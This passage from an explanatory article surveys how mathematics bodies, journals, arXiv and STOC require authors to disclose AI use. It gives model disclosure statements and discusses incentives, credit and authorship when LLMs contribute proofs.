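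A working group of 16, convened by Jim Portegies, spent the next eight months on the text. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, told Scientific American (*Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*) that no other writing project had involved so much debate for such a short document. The group published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* on 2 June 2026. On the same day Christoph Sorger, secretary general of the International Mathematical Union (IMU), announced the union's endorsement to its member organisations in *The IMU endorses the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026). The Royal Dutch Mathematical Society and the Mathlib Initiative have also endorsed the declaration. By late November 4,445 people had signed it, each using an ORCID, a researcher identifier.

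The Declaration contains 23 recommendations, 11 of them for individual mathematicians. Four of these concern what an author declares and answers for:

- **Disclosure.** Authors should declare all automated tools, including proof assistants and other mathematical software, in a section called "Tool and computational resource disclosure".
- **Correctness.** Only the human authors are responsible for the arguments and for complete and accurate citations.
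- **Authorship.** Credit and responsibility belong to people and should not go to automated systems.
- **Attribution.** Authors should make an effort to find and credit the sources behind an AI's output. If they can't do so satisfactorily, they should say so in the paper.

The recommendation on attribution takes the most extra work to follow. If Guruswami and Gopalan had never come across Alon's earlier version of the proof that GPT-5 gave them, following the Declaration would have meant reporting that the argument came from an LLM and that they couldn't trace its source.

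The Declaration sets no penalties, and signing it doesn't show that someone follows it. Authors are more likely to face enforceable rules when they submit a paper.

### What societies and journals require

The London Mathematical Society has one of the broadest rules, requiring authors to declare any use of AI, whether for generating ideas, performing calculations, constructing or verifying proofs, or improving the language. They must name the tool and describe its contribution, either at the relevant point in the paper or in the acknowledgements. They must declare ordinary mathematical software only if they used it for a substantial part of the work. Editors can ask for more details, so it is worth keeping the chat logs. The society also tells authors to check the tool's terms of use, in case the company claims ownership of what they enter or limits how they can use it.

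The American Mathematical Society's *Use of Artificial Intelligence* repeats a statement that the Committee on Publication Ethics, which advises journals, issued in February 2023. The statement requires authors to disclose AI used in writing the manuscript, producing images, or collecting and analysing data. The disclosure belongs in the "Materials and Methods (or similar section)", which few mathematics papers have. The statement doesn't mention proofs, so an author who rewrote an LLM's proof by hand could argue that it doesn't apply, but leaving out the disclosure would defeat its purpose.

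The Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM) asks for the most detail. According to *Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics (SIAM)*, a summary that the illustration company BioRender last checked in May 2026, a simple acknowledgement is enough when authors use AI for spelling, grammar and style. For any other use, they must give the model and version, the date, the prompt, the content that the AI changed or generated and, where possible, the code or data needed to reproduce the result. For serious breaches, SIAM can reject a paper, limit the authors' future submissions, notify their institutions or retract a published article.

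Commercial publishers have their own AI policies. Authors who submit to PRIMUS, a journal on teaching undergraduate mathematics, must confirm that they follow the policy of its publisher, Taylor & Francis. PRIMUS (2025) is open to responsible use of LLMs if the paper meets its usual standards. Rules on images can be stricter than rules on text. Usher Institute's *Here's what the publishers exactly said about AI use* quotes one policy that allows AI-made images only when the AI is part of the research method. A mathematician who wants an LLM to draw diagrams should therefore check the journal's image policy first.

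STOC's 2027 call for papers requires authors to disclose substantive AI use but exempts minor copy-editing of their own text. An author who later submits the same paper to a London Mathematical Society journal must declare the AI copy-editing too.

| Rules | What authors declare | Where | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | All automated tools, including proof assistants | A separate section | Left to the authors |
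| London Mathematical Society | Any use of AI | The relevant point in the paper, or the acknowledgements | Tool and contribution |
| American Mathematical Society | AI used for writing, images or data | Methods or a similar section | Tool and how authors used it |
| SIAM, according to BioRender | Any use, with a simple acknowledgement for polishing | Acknowledgements | Model, version, date, prompt, content, and code or data where possible |
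| STOC | Substantive use | In the paper | Left to the authors |

Authors often don't know at the start where they will publish, so the simplest solution is to keep the records SIAM would want. They can leave out unneeded details later, but a prompt from a year ago is hard to reconstruct.

### Statements for the five tasks

A useful disclosure names the part of the paper that the AI affected. "We used AI to assist with the proofs" could mean that an LLM fixed a sign or that it proved the main theorem. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026), a study of computer science papers, lists what a disclosure can contain: the task, the model, the reason for using AI, the tasks done without it, the authors' own work and checking, a declaration of responsibility, and the policy that led to the disclosure. In mathematics the task, the model and the checking matter most,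 because a referee can use them to decide what to look at and how sceptical to be.

The statements below are for an imaginary paper. The fourth is for a lemma that turns out to contain the main idea.

| Task | Model statement |
|---|---|
| Literature search | "In September 2026 we used GPT-5.6 Sol and TheoremSearch to look for earlier proofs of Theorem 1 and found none. The search led us to the 1982 paper that proves Lemma 2, and we checked its hypotheses against ours." |
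| Counterexample search | "Claude Fable 5 wrote the program that found the graph in Section 3. We confirmed the graph's properties with a separate program that uses exact arithmetic, and we have posted both programs with the paper." |
| Bridging lemma | "GPT-5.6 Sol proved Lemma 7 from our statement of it. We checked and rewrote the proof, and we looked for its source but found none." |
| Lemma that contains the main idea | "GPT-5.6 Sol suggested the random construction in Section 4, on which the main theorem depends. We had asked it only for a weaker bound." |
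| Proof review | "Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed a complete draft and found a missing case in Lemma 5. We proved that case ourselves." |
| Formalisation | "Claude Fable 5 wrote the Lean proof of Theorem 1. We wrote the formal statement, compared its definitions with the paper and confirmed that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms; we have not formalised Section 6." |

The paper should then say that the authors take responsibility for all of it. If an LLM proved a lemma, a short note beside the lemma also helps, because a referee may read the proof before reaching the acknowledgements.

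Published statements are often less specific. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao discloses that he used AI to search the literature, generate diagrams, autocomplete text and turn his lecture slides into a paper, but he doesn't name the tools. This disclosure is probably enough for an essay without theorems, but it would not meet the London Mathematical Society's rule.

Jin and colleagues include a short section headed "Disclosure of AI Use" before their references. They say they used ChatGPT for language editing, organisation and preparing the manuscript, and Codex for collecting, processing and analysing data and making figures. They also say they reviewed all the output and take full responsibility for the paper. The section gives no version numbers and doesn't mention GPT-5.6 Terra, the model that classified all 32,944 papers. They describe that model in their account of the method,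 so someone who read only the disclosure would miss the study's most important use of AI. Versions were often missing from their data too. Many authors had written only "ChatGPT" or "Claude", so the counts show which product names authors reported, not which models they used.

William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, opens his essay *On AI Disclosures* (2026) by naming GPT-5.6 Sol and listing what he used it for, including finding legal precedents on reasoning under uncertainty and recalling words he could define but not remember. He says he wrote all the text himself. He wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure, and authors to treat it as part of the research rather than as a chore.

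Acuaviva and Acuaviva show how to report a larger contribution from AI. Their five results on Banach spaces came largely from ChatGPT, and for each problem they name the person who proposed it and describe how complete the model's output was. Four of the outputs were essentially correct, apart from small errors and a few wrong or imprecise citations. The fifth had the right structure, but some parts of the proof were only sketched and the authors had to reorganise it. They also put the original outputs online so readers can compare them with the published proofs.

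### arXiv's one-year ban

Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) reports that arXiv will ban authors for a year if it finds "incontrovertible evidence" in a submission that they didn't check what an LLM wrote. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computing section, announced the penalty in May 2026. His examples of such evidence were hallucinated references and remarks the LLM had addressed to the author, such as an offer to change a summary or a reminder to fill in the real numbers.

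The penalty is for failing to check, not for using AI. A false lemma would not normally trigger it, because people write false lemmas too. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the policy enforces existing standards and doesn't add a new rule. arXiv finds suspect papers through a detection algorithm and reader complaints.

Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. Dietterich said they would then have to get each new paper accepted by a reputable peer-reviewed venue before posting it. According to Sigurðsson, arXiv imposes this condition in some cases and usually lifts it after three such papers. arXiv typically holds all co-authors responsible if they agreed to be listed. One person's careless bibliography can therefore bar every author from posting for a year, so it helps to have a second author open every reference before submission.

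Research integrity specialists welcomed the policy but doubted that arXiv could enforce it. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supported it because it is aimed mainly at paper mills, which sell fake papers, and lets authors appeal. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University pointed to a study that found nearly 150,000 hallucinated references on four preprint servers in 2025. arXiv received more than 30,000 submissions in March 2026, and its staff would have to judge each suspected case and answer each appeal. Richardson said authors would have little reason to change if arXiv pursued only a few cases.

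Sigurðsson says the difficulty with detection tools lies in testing and deploying them, because they soon go out of date as AI improves and users adapt. Careless offenders will probably be the easiest to catch. An author who runs every reference through an automatic lookup will escape the ban even without having read any of the papers.

### STOC's rules for 2027

STOC has tried to make authors show that they understand their papers. According to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, its 99-person programme committee was worried about too many submissions, more mediocre ones, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. Submissions had risen in a year by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS, two other theory conferences. The committee expected submissions to STOC to rise from about 800 to between 1,200 and 1,600, or more if it did nothing.

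The committee's main changes were:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Submissions carry the authors' names, and every listed author must be human.
- Authors must post the paper on arXiv before the deadline, in the same version that they submit.
- An author must explain the paper in a video of 20 to 30 minutes.
- Authors and reviewers may use LLMs but must disclose it.

The committee suggests that every paper include an "AI methodology" paragraph, even if the authors used no AI. Currently, when a paper has no such statement, readers usually can't tell whether the authors used no AI or didn't mention it.

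Public posting also removes the confidentiality problem with AI refereeing. Reviewers still need the authors' consent to use AI, and each review has to describe how they used it. Because papers must be on arXiv, a one-year arXiv ban would also keep an author out of STOC unless the committee made an exception.

STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice the usual number and more than the top of the committee's range. The limit of five per author probably made little difference, though nobody knows how many submissions there would have been without it. In Jin and colleagues' sample of mathematics papers with substantive AI use, one author appeared on 20 papers over nearly six months, but more than 95% appeared on only one or two, so a limit of five restrains few people.

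The video is a more direct test of understanding. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* require a listed author to be visible and give the talk, though AI may help with the slides and editing. STOC treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits, but they don't have to watch the video. The talks for 1,665 papers would total 555 to 833 hours, or six to eight hours per committee member if only one member watched each talk.

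The test has weaknesses because an author can read out a script that an LLM wrote, and reviewers can't interrupt a recording with questions. A nervous speaker, or one working in a second language, may understand the proof and still give a poor talk. Production quality doesn't count under the instructions, which helps authors with bad sound but not those who speak poorly. A reviewer would learn more from a ten-minute conversation, but the committee would have to arrange 1,665 of them.

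FOCS, the other leading theory conference, is considering similar changes. In the *FOCS community survey*, Rabani, Canetti and Servedio ask researchers whether they support a submission limit, a video and public posting, and whether AI-assisted papers should have to meet a different standard from papers written without AI. The survey is open until 4 January 2027 and is not binding.

### Should authors publish their prompts and a formal proof?

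Axel Boldt, a mathematician at Metropolitan State University in Minnesota, thinks current norms are too lax. He wants anyone who reports a result from an LLM to publish the exact model version, the prompts and the harness, along with a Lean proof and an explanation written by a person. He compares keeping prompts secret to the way sixteenth-century mathematicians hid their solution of the cubic equation.

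His model for this is OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture in July 2026. A bridge is an edge whose removal disconnects part of a graph. The conjecture, open since the 1970s, is that every graph without bridges has a list of cycles that together use each edge exactly twice. In the graph formed by the corners and edges of a tetrahedron, the four triangular faces do this, since their 12 sides cover each of the six edges twice. OpenAI released the proof with a Lean version and the full two-page prompt, which told independent agents to try different approaches and other agents to attack their work. Any mathematician can copy that technique, but OpenAI did not say which version of the model it used. For the unit-distance disproof, it released the model's working notes but not the prompt or the exact version.

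SIAM's rules already require prompts, so Boldt is not quite right that existing norms leave them out. He answers two objections to his demands. The first is that nobody can reproduce a result exactly, because an LLM gives different answers to the same prompt. He replies that others can run the prompt several times and compare the results, and that chemists likewise report their set-up in detail although chance affects every experiment. The second is that the demands are unfair, because other mathematicians don't face them. He replies that authors who use LLMs do much less of the work, and that stricter requirements would protect referees from a flood of poor papers.

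Publishing prompts has practical drawbacks too. Readers may learn something useful from a single prompt for a bridging lemma, but they learn little from one for a long project, because the result depends on hundreds of later exchanges. In the search that Donald Knuth described, Claude's log of 31 attempts was far more informative than the opening prompt. Publishing everything could also reveal a co-author's unpublished ideas or plans for the next paper. A reasonable compromise is to publish the prompts that produced a result in the paper and describe the rest in a few sentences.

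Requiring a formal proof is harder to justify as a general rule, since some lemmas take far longer to formalise than to referee. Boldt accepts that most authors can't write code to mathlib's standard and doesn't ask them to. The Leiden Declaration asks for formal proofs only "where feasible and appropriate", which suits short lemmas better. A requirement is much easier to justify when the argument is long, the authors are new to the field and a referee would otherwise have to do their checking for them.

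### Does honest disclosure cost authors credit?

Stricter demands on authors who disclose AI use may encourage others to hide it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva warn that if mathematicians automatically value AI-assisted theorems less, and undisclosed help is hard to detect, dishonest authors will gain an advantage over honest ones. The danger is greatest for people early in their careers, because one or two results can decide whether they get a job.

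A simple model shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose that disclosure costs an author a fraction d of the credit for a theorem. Someone who hides the AI's help keeps full credit, but is found out with probability q and then loses L, measured in theorems' worth of credit. Hiding it pays on average when

d > q × L

If disclosure halves the credit and one concealment in 20 comes to light, the penalty must exceed the credit for ten theorems to make honesty the better choice. Many mathematicians would be honest anyway, but a norm that relies on this puts them at a disadvantage. The detection rate, q, is hard to raise because an author can rewrite a proof by hand and leave no trace of AI use. Reducing d, the share of credit lost through disclosure, is more promising.

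Acuaviva and Acuaviva would reduce it by judging a theorem on its content, the quality of its ideas and its exposition, however the author found the theorem, while still requiring disclosure. They also say that the present attitude may lead researchers to keep their best questions away from AI for fear of losing the credit if it solves them, which would delay the answers.

Their argument works better for journals than for hiring. Journal editors want to know whether a theorem is true and interesting, which doesn't depend on who found it. A hiring committee is trying to predict what a candidate will do over the next 30 years, and it learns less about that from a theorem that ChatGPT proved from a one-line question. The committee could give credit for choosing the problem, checking the proof and explaining it, if the candidate discloses who did each. A detailed statement can therefore protect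 an author better than a vague one, since a reader who sees only "we used AI" may assume that AI did everything.

Social pressure may also help. A polite email from a colleague is a small penalty, but it is much easier to apply than a ban. During one week in September 2026, Hendrik De Bie, a professor at Ghent University, opened every new arXiv paper in two fields, noted which had AI statements and wrote to authors about their duty to report their methods. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) says he wanted to make human contact as well as collect data.

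### Results that nobody can explain

Tao thinks the outcome to avoid at all costs is authors hiding their use of AI to escape criticism. He proposes changing what mathematicians reward. He describes research as a chain in which people solve a problem, verify the solution, write it up clearly, get other mathematicians to absorb it, and work it into the standard theory. When proofs were scarce, a person who solved a problem usually helped with the other steps too, so rewarding the solution was a fair way to reward all the work. AI speeds up the first step far more than the last ones, and unread proofs pile up.

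Tao reports that the Erdős problems site has dozens of AI-generated proofs, many of them probably correct, that no expert has offered to check. In several cases the submitters said they weren't qualified to check the proofs themselves. He wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to a solution and more for exposition, refereeing and organising existing knowledge. Authors would then also lose less by disclosing AI use, because more of their credit would come from work they had done themselves.

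Polishing a proof can hide its difficult steps. In a proof written by a person, an apology or an unusually careful lemma often marks where the author struggled, so the reader knows to slow down. Tao says an LLM can remove these signs and make the hard steps look as easy as the routine ones. An author who rewrites an AI proof should therefore say which steps are difficult and describe any approaches that failed.

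Tao's rule of thumb is that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He regards a proof that nobody can explain as incomplete, even if Lean has verified it. This is a stricter test than STOC's video, because experts in a live audience can ask questions.

Tao's rule concerns publication, so it need not keep true theorems out of circulation. If Lean has checked a result and somebody has audited the statement, other mathematicians may want to use it long before anyone understands the proof. A registry such as Palomar can make the code available in the meantime, and the paper can follow once one of its authors is able to explain the proof. The rule is hard to apply to large projects, however. No single person could give an expert talk on every part of the classification of finite simple groups,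 whether in Lean or in the original articles. For work on that scale, a sensible rule would require each part to have an author who can explain it.

### A company as the author

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 articles claiming new results. Its models took about three hours on average to produce each one. Benjamin Friedman notes in Proofs and Prompts that every article lists its author as "OpenAI". Mathematics papers very rarely have a company as their author. Friedman believes OpenAI left out its mathematicians' names to show off the creative powers of its product.

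The release conflicts with the Leiden Declaration, under which credit and responsibility belong to people, but it doesn't clearly break every journal's rules. The London Mathematical Society and the American Mathematical Society say that an AI tool can't be an author. The American society adopted a statement explaining that a tool is not a legal entity and can't take responsibility, declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright. A company can do all of these, and OpenAI has corrected some of the articles and withdrawn others. SIAM and STOC require human authors, which rules out companies as well as AI tools. Other journals could remove the doubt by using the same wording.

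When a company is listed as the author, a reader with a question about a lemma has nobody to ask. If all 722 articles had named authors, Tao's rule would require those authors to be able to give an expert talk on each one. A person who needed two weeks to understand each result would take more than 25 years to prepare all the talks.

AI systems have also appeared as authors. In their reference list, Jin and colleagues credit the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture to Levent Alpöge and Claude Fable 5, and a paper on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function to Claude alone. This can be done out of honesty, since listing only people when a model found the whole proof could suggest that they found it.

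The difficulty is that mathematicians expect authors both to have found the result and to answer for it, but an author can answer for a result without having found it. Acuaviva and Acuaviva sign their paper and take responsibility for every proof in it, while saying that the key ideas came from the model. Readers therefore know whom to contact about a mistake and are not misled about who had the idea.
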